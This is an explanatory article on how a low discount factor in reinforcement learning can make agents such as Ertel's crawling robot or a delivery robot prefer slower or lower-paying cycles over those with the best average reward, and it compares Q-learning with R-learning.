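# How a discount factor can distort the objective in repeating reinforcement-learning tasks: the crawling robot and related cases

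## Discounted reward and average reward in tasks that repeat

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect reward, a number that its designer assigns to what happens. Since an action can affect rewards that arrive much later, the designer has to decide how to add up rewards that arrive at different times. Designers usually discount rewards, so that a reward counts for less the later it arrives, and a number called the discount factor sets how fast its weight falls. In a task that never ends, however, designers often care about the average reward per step over the long run, and the two measures can disagree. For example, a robot that crawls by pulling itself along with an arm may have a short gait and a longer, faster one available, and under a low discount factor the slower gait gets the higher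 score. In that case, the learning algorithm may have worked correctly but maximised a different quantity from the one the designer had in mind.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner makes one decision a minute. The state at each minute consists of the room it is in, its battery level and how dusty each room is. Its actions include cleaning where it is, driving to another room and returning to the dock to charge. The reward might be the grams of dust it picks up during the minute. The state and action together determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. A task with this structure is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model in reinforcement learning.

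A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state. For example, a policy might include "Clean the current room until the battery falls to 20 per cent, then go to the dock." Learning amounts to a search for the best policy, but "best" still has to be defined. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore wrote in their 1996 survey, *Reinforcement Learning*, that before thinking about algorithms, one has to specify how the agent should take the future into account.

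We can score a chess player by adding up the rewards it earned in a game, but the vacuum cleaner's work has no end at which to take a total. Researchers call such tasks continuing, and *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) gives as examples routing internet packets, managing a warehouse's inventory and controlling the temperature in a data centre. If the agent also keeps returning to the same states, as the vacuum cleaner does when it travels between dock and room, the task is called repeating.

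### Adding up an endless stream of rewards

The rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. Their sum, r₀ + r₁ + r₂ + …, works as an objective for chess but not for the vacuum cleaner. A policy that picks up one gram a minute has an infinite total, and so does a policy that picks up two. The second policy cleans twice as well, but we can't use the totals to choose it because neither is larger than the other.

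Two repairs entered the mathematics of planning at about the same time. As Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, recount, Ronald Howard responded to the infinite sum in 1960 by examining the average reward, also called the gain:

average reward = the limit, as n grows, of (r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁) / n

David Blackwell in 1962 took up a different device, which Richard Bellman had studied before him. It multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to but below 1:

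discounted return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

When outcomes are random, both formulas use expected rewards. With γ = 0.9, the policy that earns one gram a minute has a discounted return of 10 and the policy that earns two has a return of 20, so the two policies can be compared again. Their average rewards, 1 and 2, give the same ranking.

If the discounted return is multiplied by 1−γ, the weights on successive rewards add up to 1. For γ = 0.9, they are 10 per cent, 9 per cent, 8.1 per cent and so on. The discounted return is therefore a weighted average of the rewards, up to a constant factor, but it gives more weight to earlier rewards, while average reward weights them all equally. This difference disappears as γ approaches 1, and Dewanto and Gallagher give the corresponding theorem that (1−γ) times the discounted return tends to the average reward.

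Average reward ignores any finite opening stretch, because the effect of that stretch on the average vanishes in the limit. A vacuum cleaner that stands idle for its first week and then works perfectly therefore has the same average reward as one that works perfectly from the first day. Kaelbling and colleagues consider this a problem, and mention a refinement that breaks ties between equal averages by the extra reward earned early on. The problem is fairly mild for someone who wants a machine to run well for years, but using average reward is still a choice about how to weight rewards over time, and a designer may not want its consequences.

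The weights in a discounted return, 1, γ, γ², …, add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter to the result. A discount factor of 0.8 gives 5 steps, 0.9 gives 10 and 0.99 gives 100. The weights decline gradually, so rewards beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.8, the first five rewards carry about two thirds of the total weight, a reward five steps ahead counts for about a third of its undiscounted value, and one twenty steps ahead for about 1 per cent. Dewanto and Gallagher also give a stricter measure, the number of steps after which all later rewards together can change the discounted return by no more than a chosen error. If no reward exceeds 1 and the chosen error is 0.01, their formula gives 28 steps for γ = 0.8 and 917 for γ = 0.99. The effective horizon therefore understates how far ahead rewards can matter, but it gets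 the proportions between discount factors about right.

In tasks that end, a discount factor near 1 often helps by making the agent prefer quicker routes to its goal. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an agent with γ = 0.99 that earns a single reward of 1 on reaching its goal. Arriving in 15 steps is worth 0.86, while arriving in 17 is worth 0.84. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts.

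### Why discounting became the usual remedy

Discounting was attractive partly because it keeps the sum of rewards finite. If rewards never exceed some maximum, the discounted return is at most that maximum times 1/(1−γ), however long the task lasts.

The other main attraction of discounting is that it helps standard algorithms converge. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table that estimates each state's value, which is the discounted return the agent can expect from that state onwards. It repeatedly sweeps through the table, replacing each entry with the best available "reward now plus γ times the estimated value of the next state". Because this update multiplies any error in the next state's old estimate by γ, the largest error in the table after each sweep is at most γ times what it was before. With γ = 0.9, 22 sweeps are enough to remove nine tenths of the initial error; with γ =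 0.99, it takes 230 to guarantee the same reduction. Mathematicians call an update with this property a contraction, and it ensures that the table converges to the same correct values from any starting point.

Without the discount factor γ, the guarantee of convergence is lost. Dewanto and Gallagher note that basic value iteration in its average-reward form may fail to converge. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) makes a stronger claim about policy evaluation, the task of estimating how good a given policy is. It states that the average-reward update is not a contraction under any measure of the error. Algorithms for average reward exist, but their convergence proofs need other tools, and the same paper describes their theory as less developed than that of the discounted methods.

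Using average reward also requires some knowledge of how the states are connected. *Reinforcement Learning for Continuing Problems Using Average Reward* (Naik, 2024) describes a small task with two separate loops. The same policy earns +1 per step if the agent starts in the left loop and −1 if it starts in the right, so it has no single average reward. The usual average-reward theory excludes such cases by assumption, whereas the discounted theory holds however the states are connected. Naik also suggests a more sociological reason, that researchers use discounting because it works in tasks with an end, which most reinforcement-learning research studies.

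These are all reasons of convenience. Convenience matters, because a criterion that nobody can optimise is of little use. But these reasons concern the mathematics and researchers' habits, and they don't show whether a gram of dust tomorrow is worth less than a gram today. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) describes discounted formulations as widespread but often ill-suited to continuing tasks.

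### Artificial and inherent discounting

Sometimes a later reward is worth less than an earlier one. Dewanto and Gallagher call discounting inherent when γ encodes a fact about the task and is therefore part of the task's description. Money is the clearest case, because a sum received later has earned no interest in the meantime. A discount factor of γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ per step. Their other main case is a task that may stop at any moment for reasons outside the agent's control, such as someone switching the robot off or an engine failing.

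The second case leads to the same formula as discounting. Suppose that after every step the task ends with probability 1−γ and continues with probability γ, and that the agent simply adds up its rewards, with no discounting, until the end comes. Then:

probability that the task is still running at step t = γ × γ × … × γ (t times) = γᵗ

expected total reward = 1·r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … = discounted return

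An agent that maximises a discounted return behaves exactly as if it faced a constant risk of termination at each step and wanted the largest undiscounted total reward before then. Its expected lifetime under that risk is 1/(1−γ) steps, which is also the effective horizon. As Dewanto and Gallagher point out, this equivalence depends on the risk being constant. If the vacuum cleaner is much more likely to break near the stairs than in the kitchen, a single γ for all states and actions misrepresents the risk.

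If a task has no real interest rate or risk of termination, the discount factor is part of the solution method, and Dewanto and Gallagher call the discounting artificial. A quick calculation helps to distinguish the two cases. Suppose a robot makes ten decisions a second and its designer sets γ = 0.99. As a risk of termination, this gives the robot an expected life of ten seconds. As interest, it is a rate of about 1 per cent every tenth of a second, whereas an ordinary rate of 5 per cent a year would give a discount factor that differs from 1 only in the tenth decimal place. Unless the robot is in extraordinary danger, 0.99 cannot be a property of its task. Kaelbling and colleagues acknowledge this use of γ, listing "a mathematical trick to bound the infinite sum" alongside interest and survival as ways to interpret it.

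### What "recurrent" means

Papers on average reward often restrict themselves to recurrent tasks, a term with a strict and a loose use. In the strict sense, a task is recurrent if the agent keeps returning to every state forever under every policy, meaning every fixed rule for choosing actions. The vacuum cleaner's task is not recurrent in this sense, because a policy of staying in the dock never takes the machine back to the living room. Most tasks in which an agent may choose to stand still fail the test for the same reason. In tasks that meet the strict condition, a policy with the best average reward is also Blackwell-optimal, meaning that it stays optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

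A task repeats in the loose sense if good behaviour in it is cyclic. *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026) recommends average reward for "cycling and continuing tasks" in which an optimal policy repeatedly goes through the same states. Singh made much the same recommendation in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Average-Payoff Markovian Decision Processes* (1994), crediting it to Anton Schwartz, for problems whose best behaviour is a limit cycle, a loop that the agent settles into and repeats. Gaits and delivery rounds are such loops, so the loose sense is enough for these cases.

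### When the two criteria disagree

Discounted return and average reward rank policies the same way when each policy gives a constant reward at every step. The rankings can differ when the policy with the higher average reward starts giving it only after a delay. Kaelbling and colleagues built a small example in which the agent chooses one of three paths and then stays on it. Each path begins with some steps that give no reward and ends in a loop that gives a constant reward at every step.

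| Reward per step in the loop | Steps before the first reward | Discounted return at γ = 0.9 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 16.2 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 59.0 | 10 |
| 11 | 6 | 58.5 | 11 |

Average reward favors the path that pays 11, but discounting at γ = 0.9 narrowly favors the path that pays 10. The loop that pays 11 starts one step later, which multiplies the value of all its rewards by γ, and 11 × 0.9 is 9.9, slightly less than 10. Without discounting, the total reward from the path that pays 11 catches up ten steps after the other path's first payment and pulls ahead by one unit at every step after that. At γ = 0.9, these later gains have too little weight to change the ranking. The ranking of these two paths switches at γ = 10/11, or about 0.909. Below about 0.58, even the path that pays 2 beats both of them.

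Whether 0.9 produces a mistake here depends on why the designer chose it. If the task really has a one-in-ten chance of ending after each step, the path with a reward of 10 is the right choice, and an agent that chose the path with 11 would collect less on average. If the designer wanted the highest reward per step and picked 0.9 because it made the algorithm converge quickly, the agent has taken the wrong path. The program and its output would be identical in both cases, so determining which ranking the designer meant requires looking at the task itself.

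## The crawling robot: when the faster gait looks worse

The crawling robot is a real machine. Michel Tokic, Wolfgang Ertel and Joachim Fessler built it at the university of applied sciences in Ravensburg-Weingarten, in southern Germany, and presented it in 2009 as a classroom demonstrator for reinforcement learning. It has a block-shaped body and one arm with two joints. To move, it reaches forward, presses the tip of the arm to the ground and pulls its body after it. According to the university's project page, *Learning by Reinforcement*, it learns a gait in about 20 seconds. A larger related robot with four arms and eight joints takes five to ten minutes.

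Ertel's *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence* (2017) traces the crawling robot's mechanism to a 1997 paper by Kimura, Miyazaki and Kobayashi, and uses a simplified model of it to introduce reinforcement learning. Ertel defines the robot's task as learning a policy that lets it "move as quickly as possible to the right". This is the intended objective, which for a robot that crawls forever means covering the greatest distance per action.

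### A grid of arm positions

In the model, one joint moves the tip of the arm left or right and the other moves it up or down. Each joint has four positions, so there are 16 states. Ertel draws them as a 4×4 grid, straightening the arcs in which the real arm moves. An action moves one joint by one position, which takes the arm to a neighbouring square.

In the bottom row, the arm touches the ground. Moving the arm left in this row pulls the body one unit to the right and earns a reward of +1, while moving it right pushes the body back and earns −1. Every other action earns 0. The model is deterministic and never terminates.

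Even this small task has about 27 million policies, because each corner of the grid allows two actions, each edge square three and each inner square four. Ertel compares two of these policies. The robot takes one action per unit of time, so time is counted in actions below, and a "step" means one unit of forward movement.

The three-step gait uses the full width of the grid. The arm comes down in the rightmost column, pulls left three times, lifts, and swings three squares back to the right. That makes 3 steps in 8 actions, or 0.375 per action. The two-step gait leaves out the rightmost column, so the arm comes down, pulls twice, lifts, and swings back two squares. That makes 2 steps in 6 actions, or 0.333 per action. The three-step gait is faster by an eighth.

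Ertel starts the robot with its arm in the top left corner. For the three-step gait, the arm first has to travel three squares right and three down. These six actions earn nothing, so the first three rewards carry the weights γ⁶, γ⁷ and γ⁸, and the pattern repeats every eight actions. The two-step gait needs only five unrewarded actions at the start and repeats every six. Adding up the two geometric series gives:

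discounted return of the three-step gait = γ⁶(1 + γ + γ²) / (1 − γ⁸)

discounted return of the two-step gait = γ⁵(1 + γ) / (1 − γ⁶)

| Discount factor | Three-step gait | Two-step gait |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.53 | 2.39 |
| 0.8375 | 1.156 | 1.156 |
| 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

These are the values in Ertel's table, except that he prints 2.52 where the formula gives 2.529. The faster gait has the higher value at a discount factor of 0.9, the two are equal at about 0.8375, and the slower gait has the higher value at 0.8.

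Ertel concludes from the table that a larger γ gives the evaluation a longer time horizon. But he also wants the robot to move as quickly as possible, and at γ = 0.8 the best-scoring policy is not the fastest. Naik and colleagues make the general point that in continuing tasks the discount factor "actually changes the problem being solved".

### Why the order reverses

The longer stroke needs one more unrewarded action before it can begin, because the arm has to reach one square further. We can see how this affects the score by listing the action on which each step of forward movement occurs. This list and the calculations from here on are our own, based on Ertel's model, and he does not report them.

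| Step of forward movement | Three-step gait: arrives on action | Two-step gait: arrives on action |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7 | 6 |
| 2nd | 8 | 7 |
| 3rd | 9 | 12 |
| 4th | 15 | 13 |
| 5th | 16 | 18 |
| 6th | 17 | 19 |
| 7th | 23 | 24 |
| 8th | 24 | 25 |
| 9th | 25 | 30 |

The robot takes its first, second and fourth steps later with the three-step gait than with the two-step gait. The tenth step comes on action 31 with both gaits, and all the remaining steps come earlier with the three-step gait. The third step comes three actions earlier, because with the two-step gait the robot has to lift its arm and reach out again before taking it.

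With γ = 0.8, the delay to the first two steps reduces the three-step gait's discounted return by 0.118, and the early arrival of the third step adds back only 0.082. The later gains are too heavily discounted to make up the difference. With γ = 0.9, the same delay reduces the return by 0.112, and the third step alone adds back 0.117. The loss from the delay is nearly the same under both discount factors, but the gains that follow are larger with γ = 0.9.

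The exact threshold comes from comparing the two formulas. We can multiply both returns by (1 − γ)(1 − γ⁶)(1 − γ⁸)/γ⁵, which is positive and so leaves their order alone. The three-step return becomes γ(1 − γ³)(1 − γ⁶) and the two-step return becomes (1 − γ²)(1 − γ⁸). Subtracting the second from the first and factorising gives:

(1 − γ)² (1 + γ) (γ³ + γ⁵ − 1)

The first two factors are positive for every γ below 1, so the sign depends on the last one. The three-step gait wins when γ³ + γ⁵ is greater than 1, so the threshold discount factor is about 0.838.

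A delay of one action would not matter much if it occurred only once, but the robot faces the same choice in every cycle. After each stroke, the arm is at the left edge of the grid, and the robot has to reach either two squares or three before the next stroke. A policy depends only on the state, so an agent that skips the third square to avoid the delay will skip it every time. Over 24 actions, the three-step gait completes three cycles and covers 9 units, while the two-step gait completes four and covers 8. With the two-step gait, the robot therefore falls another unit behind every 24 actions for as long as it runs.

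When the arm is in the third column of the grid, just above the ground, the best action depends on the discount factor. Moving down starts a two-step stroke, and moving right prepares a three-step one. Assuming the best behaviour afterwards, moving down has a value of 1.95 and moving right 1.89 when γ = 0.8. When γ = 0.9, the values are 3.76 for moving down and 3.85 for moving right. Neither action earns any immediate reward, so the difference comes entirely from discounted later rewards.

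More training would not correct the choice. Ertel's book proves that Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns a score for each action in each state from experience, converges to the correct discounted values in a deterministic task like this one. The proof requires only that rewards are bounded, γ is below 1 and the robot keeps trying every action in every state. At γ = 0.8, the correct discounted values favour the two-step gait, so a robot that learns perfectly will settle on it. Someone watching it crawl would also have trouble telling whether its arm, its reward or its discount factor caused the short strokes.

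In a task without an end, penalizing the robot for each action does not change the ranking of the gaits, so it would not make the robot favor the more efficient one. Every policy takes exactly one action per unit of time, so a penalty of c per action lowers every policy's discounted return by the same amount, c/(1 − γ). The two-step gait would still lead by 0.03 at γ = 0.8.

### If the robot runs only briefly

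The low discount factor might be justified if the robot will run only briefly, because early progress would then be worth more and the two-step gait would be a sensible choice. We can test this by using the table of arrival times to count the total distance after each action, without discounting.

The three-step gait is behind after actions 6, 7, 13 and 14, by one unit each time. After all other actions it is level or ahead, and from action 39 onwards it is always ahead.

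| Length of run in actions | Distance with the three-step gait | Distance with the two-step gait |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 14 | 3 | 4 |
| 20 | 6 | 6 |
| 50 | 18 | 16 |
| 100 | 36 | 32 |

The only fixed run lengths that would give a designer reason to prefer the shorter stroke are 6, 7, 13 and 14 actions. Knowing that the run will be short is therefore not enough to justify that choice, since the three-step gait does better over ten actions.

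The discounted score can still favour the two-step gait because it averages over many possible run lengths and gives the shortest ones most of the weight. Discounting with γ = 0.8 is equivalent to a one-in-five chance that the robot stops for good after each action. 67 per cent of runs then end within the first five actions, before either gait has moved the body. Another 14 per cent end at one of the four moments when the two-step gait is ahead, and about 11 per cent end when the three-step gait is ahead. The remaining runs end in a tie. Averaged over all runs, the two-step gait covers slightly more ground.

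So the two-step gait is the correct choice for a robot with an expected life of five actions. The two gaits break even at an expected life of about 6.2 actions, less than the seven actions the three-step gait needs to produce its first forward movement. A discount factor of 0.8 is artificial here, because a robot in that much danger would not survive its training, which according to Ertel takes the physical crawler about 30 seconds on a 5×5 grid.

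### Shorter and longer strokes

A low enough discount factor can select a gait even slower than the two-step one. A one-step gait pulls once, lifts, swings back one square and lowers, which makes 1 step in 4 actions, or 0.25 per action. Starting from the top left corner, its first reward comes after only four unrewarded actions, and its discounted return is γ⁴/(1 − γ⁴). Comparing this with the two-step gait's return, as before, gives γ + γ³ = 1, or γ of about 0.682. Below that value the one-step gait has the highest discounted return, and the robot crawls a third slower than it could.

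If the arm has a wider range, longer strokes become possible. A stroke of k steps takes 2k + 2 actions per cycle: k pulls, k moves to swing the arm back, and one each to lift and lower it. Its average reward is k/(2k + 2), which rises with k towards one half, because the robot spreads the cost of lifting and lowering over more steps. Average reward therefore ranks every longer stroke above every shorter one. It also has no discount factor to set, which Dewanto and Gallagher count among its benefits in recurrent tasks. The discounted ranking depends on γ, and each additional step in the stroke demands a higher value:

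| Steps in the stroke | Average reward | Beats the next shorter stroke when γ exceeds | Effective horizon at that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | – | – |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.682 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.838 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 0.400 | 0.902 | 10.2 |
| 5 | 0.417 | 0.934 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 0.455 | 0.982 | 55.2 |

The horizons in the last column are very close to k(k + 1)/2, so for long strokes the required horizon grows roughly as k²/2. Lengthening a stroke from k − 1 to k steps raises the average reward per action by 1/(2k(k + 1)), which shrinks with the square of k. But the extra reach also causes an initial loss of roughly a quarter of a unit, after smoothing out the ups and downs within each cycle, and this loss is about the same however long the stroke is. Dividing it by the gain per action gives k(k + 1)/2, the number of actions needed to make up the loss.

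The same table shows that the highest discount-factor thresholds are needed only for the smallest gains in speed. A robot that uses nine-step strokes instead of ten-step ones is only 1 per cent slower. But a discount factor well below the threshold shortens the stroke by more than one step. With an arm capable of ten-step strokes and γ = 0.8, the two-step gait still scores best, and the robot moves 27 per cent slower than it could. At γ = 0.9, it would use three-step strokes and lose about 17 per cent of its speed. The general theory of such thresholds has to deal with many policies at once, but even the crawler shows that a discount factor that works on one grid can fail on a slightly larger one.

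Ertel uses γ = 0.9 in his worked examples, and at that value the stroke with the highest discounted return on the 4×4 grid is also the fastest. Adding a fifth row and column makes a faster four-step stroke possible, with an average reward of 0.4 per action. From the top left corner, its discounted return is 2.273, compared with 2.276 for the three-step stroke. The difference is tiny, but an exact algorithm would still choose the three-step stroke and leave the last column unused.

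### The physical robot

Unlike the model, the two physical crawlers that Ertel describes learn to crawl efficiently without lifting the arm off the ground. On some surfaces the tip grips when the arm pulls and slides when the arm reaches forward, so lifting the arm gains little. The robot detects this through its distance sensor. Ertel also reports that a crawler with a defective servo, which slipped at a certain angle, still learned to hobble forward, and that the robot can find a suitable gait for each of several carpets.

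In the model, a longer stroke is faster only because it spreads two wasted actions, lifting and lowering the arm, over more steps. If the arm can slide forward without pushing the body back, the robot needs neither action. A stroke of k steps then takes 2k actions and has an average reward of one half for every k, so short strokes are as fast as long ones, and an agent with a low discount factor loses no speed by choosing short ones. A real floor will usually fall between these two cases, with some slipping in both directions. The thresholds of 0.682, 0.838 and 0.902 therefore apply only to the model with a lifted arm, and finding the corresponding values for a physical crawler would require measuring its rewards on the floor where it runs.

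### The crawler in the classroom

Many students meet the crawler as a simulation in a widely reused set of programming projects developed under John DeNero and Dan Klein at the University of California, Berkeley. In *crawler.py*, the robot has 9 positions for its arm and 13 for the hand at the end of it, which makes 117 states. The reward for an action is the distance it moves the body forward. While the robot learns, the screen shows its "100-step Avg Velocity", a smoothed average of its forward movement per action over roughly the last hundred actions.

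That figure is an estimate of average reward, but the learning algorithm maximises discounted return. In *graphicsCrawlerDisplay.py*, DeNero and Klein initially set the discount factor to 0.8, the value at which the slower gait wins in Ertel's model. Students can change it with buttons in the control window. One press up gives 0.850, one press down gives 0.739 and two presses down give 0.667. In Ertel's model, these settings would select the three-step, two-step and one-step gaits respectively. The Berkeley robot has a finer grid, and the distance a pull moves its body depends on its joint angles, so its thresholds will differ. Students can still easily look for the effect in this program by raising the discount factor and checking whether the displayed velocity rises too.

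Course instructions do not always encourage this. James Madison University's *Project 4*, last updated in 2024, tells students that the learning rate and the exploration rate are parameters of the algorithm, whereas the discount factor "is a property of the environment". This wording follows textbooks, which often list γ as part of a Markov decision process, and it would be right if the discounting were inherent in the task. In the Berkeley program, however, the code passes γ only to the learning algorithm. The simulated world has no interest rate or risk of termination, and it resets only when the robot has no possible action, which never happens. In their reports, students describe how many steps the crawler needed before it crawled well and how they set the exploration and learning rates, so they can finish without asking whether the discount factor affected which gait the robot learned.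 George Mason University's *Project 3* also includes the crawler, as code for students to run but not edit.

In *A crawler learns to walk*, a more recent re-creation, scottn66 divided the joint angles more finely, into 36 and 52 positions, for 1,872 states. scottn66 gives the robot's only objective as the highest long-run average reward per step, but trains it on discounted reward with γ = 0.95. scottn66 also warns that with γ much below 0.8 the robot cannot connect lowering its hand with the forward movement that follows, and that at γ = 0.5 it will never find the crawling cycle.

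This warning concerns a different failure from the one in Ertel's table. In his model, the one-step gait has a positive discounted return at every γ above 0, and standing still has a return of 0, so even at γ = 0.5 the best policy is to crawl. An agent may still fail to discover a gait if its discounted reward is so small that learning takes very long to pick it up. Longer training or more exploration can fix that problem, but not a discounted ranking that puts the slower gait first.

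Experiments with parameters tend to mix the two failures. *Learning motor primitives on a small crawling robot using Q-Learning* describes a school-project crawler with two motors, each with seven positions, giving 49 states. Its builders measured rewards with encoders on the wheels, adjusted the resulting table, and then used a search program to choose the learning parameters in simulation. The search allowed any γ between 0.1 and 1 and scored each setting by the mean reward per action over 50,000 training actions. The builders therefore judged the robot by its average reward, although it learned from a discounted objective.

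The search settled on a discount factor of about 0.96 with one exploration method and 0.98 with another. With the first method, early attempts at 0.69 and 0.63 scored about −55 and −54 per action, compared with −30 for the best setting. These scores include a penalty of 50 for each action. Without it, the early attempts score slightly below zero, so on average those robots were not crawling forward at all, and their low scores do not show a preference for a slower gait. The search also changed the learning rate and the exploration schedule along with γ, so we can't attribute the improvement to any one of them. scottn66's search over seven parameters has the same limitation. Its best runs cluster at high values of γ, but each setting had only two training runs, and two runs with identical settings could differ fivefold in distance.

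Isolating the discount factor's effect on the ranking requires calculating the best policy for each γ exactly instead of learning it. Ertel's grid is small enough to do this by hand, so despite its simplifications it gives clearer evidence of the reversal than the searches on larger crawlers do.

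## Round trips: the delivery robot and the two-choice loop

The crawler's two gaits differ both in cycle length and in how long the robot waits for its first reward, so the example does not show which difference matters. Tasks with simpler loops can separate them. Mahadevan (1996), in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, used a delivery robot that earns +5 for each round trip from home to a printer and +20 for each round trip to a more distant mailroom. The robot chooses again each time it returns home, and the task never ends. Mahadevan ran Q-learning, the discounted algorithm introduced with the crawler, at discount factors of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, and compared it with R-learning, which maximises average reward.

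### Two short trips or one long one

Suppose a trip to the printer takes 5 steps, a trip to the mailroom takes 10, and the robot receives its reward on the last step of each trip. The average reward is then 1 per step for the printer and 2 per step for the mailroom, so a designer who wants the most reward per step wants the robot to go to the mailroom.

The robot can make two printer trips in the time of one mailroom trip. Over ten steps, it gets either 5 on the fifth step and another 5 on the tenth from the printer, or 20 on the tenth from the mailroom. Choosing the mailroom gives it 5 less on the fifth step and 15 more on the tenth. Because the 15 arrives five steps later than the 5, discounting multiplies it by a further γ⁵. The mailroom therefore has the higher discounted return if 15γ⁵ > 5, which means γ⁵ > 1/3, or γ above about 0.803. After ten steps the robot is back at home in either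 case and faces the same choice again, so the threshold also holds for the endless task.

| Discount factor | Discounted return, printer | Discounted return, mailroom |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.44 | 0.83 |
| 0.803 | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| 0.9 | 8.01 | 11.90 |
| 0.99 | 98.0 | 191.1 |

At γ = 0.7, the printer therefore ranks above the mailroom, while at Mahadevan's other two settings, 0.9 and 0.99, the mailroom ranks higher. With enough training at γ = 0.7, a Q-learning robot will settle on the printer and collect half the reward it could. As with the crawler, that choice would be justified only if the robot's expected life were very short, here below about 5.1 steps.

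### The rule for two loops

The same comparison works for any two loops that start from the same state. Let the shorter loop take m steps and pay A on its last step, and let the longer one take n steps and pay B on its last step. For the shorter loop:

average reward = A/m

discounted return = Aγᵐ⁻¹ / (1 − γᵐ)

The formulas for the longer loop have B and n in place of A and m. The longer loop has the higher average reward if B/A is greater than n/m. It has the higher discounted return if

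B/A > (γ⁻ⁿ − 1) / (γ⁻ᵐ − 1)

The right-hand side approaches n/m as γ approaches 1, and it grows as γ falls. A lower discount factor thus raises the price at which the longer trip becomes worthwhile. For loops of 5 and 10 steps, the right-hand side simplifies to γ⁻⁵ + 1, which gives the smallest mailroom reward that would make the robot go there:

| Criterion | Mailroom reward needed to beat a printer reward of 5 |
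|---|---|
| Average reward | 10 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.99 | 10.26 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.9 | 13.47 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.8 | 20.26 |
| Discounting, γ = 0.7 | 34.75 |

The mailroom's reward of 20 is twice the amount at which its average reward would equal the printer's, so a discount factor as low as 0.81 still gives the intended result. If the reward were 12, the mailroom's average reward would still be a fifth higher than the printer's, but the threshold would rise to about 0.935 and a robot with γ = 0.9 would go to the printer.

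The threshold also depends on how often the robot makes decisions. If it decides ten times as often, the same two trips take 50 and 100 steps, and the condition becomes γ⁵⁰ > 1/3, or γ above about 0.978. With a discount factor of 0.9, the robot now chooses the printer, even though the building and the rewards haven't changed. An engineer who upgrades the controller but keeps the old discount factor could therefore change the robot's destination by accident.

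### How Q-learning and R-learning evaluate a trip

Q-learning keeps a table with an entry for each action in each state. After every action, it moves the corresponding entry part of the way towards

reward + γ × (highest entry in the next state)

R-learning comes from Schwartz (1993), in *Thinking Locally to Act Globally*. It keeps a similar table and one additional number, ρ, which estimates the average reward of the current policy. Its entries move towards

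reward − ρ + (highest entry in the next state)

Whenever the agent takes the action its table ranks highest, R-learning also updates ρ. It moves ρ part of the way towards the reward plus the next state's highest entry minus the current state's highest entry.

If the delivery robot has so far served only the printer, ρ is close to 1. A trip's net value is its reward minus ρ for each step. With ρ at 1, a printer trip earns 5 over 5 steps, for a net value of 0, while a mailroom trip earns 20 over 10 steps, for a net value of 10. Once the robot has tried the mailroom often enough for its table to reflect this, it switches, and ρ rises to 2. The mailroom trip then has a net value of 0 and the printer trip −5, so the robot has no reason to switch back. Schwartz describes ρ as a price that the agent pays for its time, and the price adjusts to what the agent could be earning.

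Subtracting ρ, like a fixed penalty on each of the crawler's actions, would not change the discounted ranking by itself. The robot changes its destination because R-learning leaves out γ, and subtracting ρ makes that possible by keeping the table's entries from growing without limit. Other methods subtract the average reward but keep the discount factor. *Demystifying Discounting* (Naik, 2024) calls this reward centering and recommends it because it improves discounted algorithms, especially as γ approaches 1. At γ = 0.7, however, an algorithm with centred rewards would still favour the printer.

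### Why a high discount factor slows learning

If 0.99 gives the right answer, a designer might simply use 0.99. The difficulty is that the entries in the table become much larger while the difference between them hardly grows. The next table compares going to the mailroom every time with making one printer trip first and going to the mailroom from then on:

| Discount factor | Mailroom now | Printer once, then mailroom | Difference |
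|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11.90 | 10.31 | 1.59 |
| 0.99 | 191.1 | 186.5 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 1,991.0 | 1,986.1 | 5.0 |

The difference approaches 5, which is also the gap between R-learning's values of 0 and −5. But with γ = 0.999 it is only a quarter of 1 per cent of the values, so small errors in the estimates can hide it. Schwartz calls this problem indifference. He calls a second problem ramping. Q-learning usually starts with all entries at zero, and they may take a very long time to rise to their final level. Until they do, an action can look better only because its entry has risen faster.

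Schwartz tested this on a simulated task with two cycles, in which the agent's choice matters in only one state and the shorter cycle gives less reward per step. He had to raise γ from 0.9, the value in his other experiments, to 0.99 before Q-learning could learn the policy with the best average reward. With γ at 0.99, R-learning learned this policy about seven times as fast as Q-learning, averaged over 100 runs. With γ at 0.999, it was more than forty times as fast. According to Schwartz, the values of the shorter cycle rise faster, which makes that cycle look better during the long period before the values converge.

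A Q-learning robot may therefore keep choosing the short loop until it has trained long enough, even if its discount factor is above the threshold. The factors of seven and forty come from one small task with fixed learning rates, so they are better evidence of the effect's direction in other tasks than of its size.

R-learning also has difficulties. In another of Schwartz's tasks, adding 100 to every reward made R-learning stall while ρ rose from zero to its correct value of 101. Mahadevan tested R-learning in a grid world with random outcomes and in a simulated robot environment, and found it quite sensitive to how the agent explores. It could also get stuck in suboptimal limit cycles, which for the delivery robot would mean making printer trips endlessly. An agent with the right objective can therefore still end up in the wrong loop, although better exploration could then get it out.

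Schwartz had no proof that R-learning converges. In *Model-free Learning With Average Reward*, a section of their 1996 survey, Kaelbling and colleagues noted that it seemed to have convergence problems on some tasks, but that several researchers preferred it to Q-learning because they found average reward closer to the problem they wanted to solve. Naik later helped develop algorithms that use the same prediction error to update both the values and the estimate of average reward, which made it possible to prove convergence for methods that store their values in tables.

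### A choice between an early and a late reward

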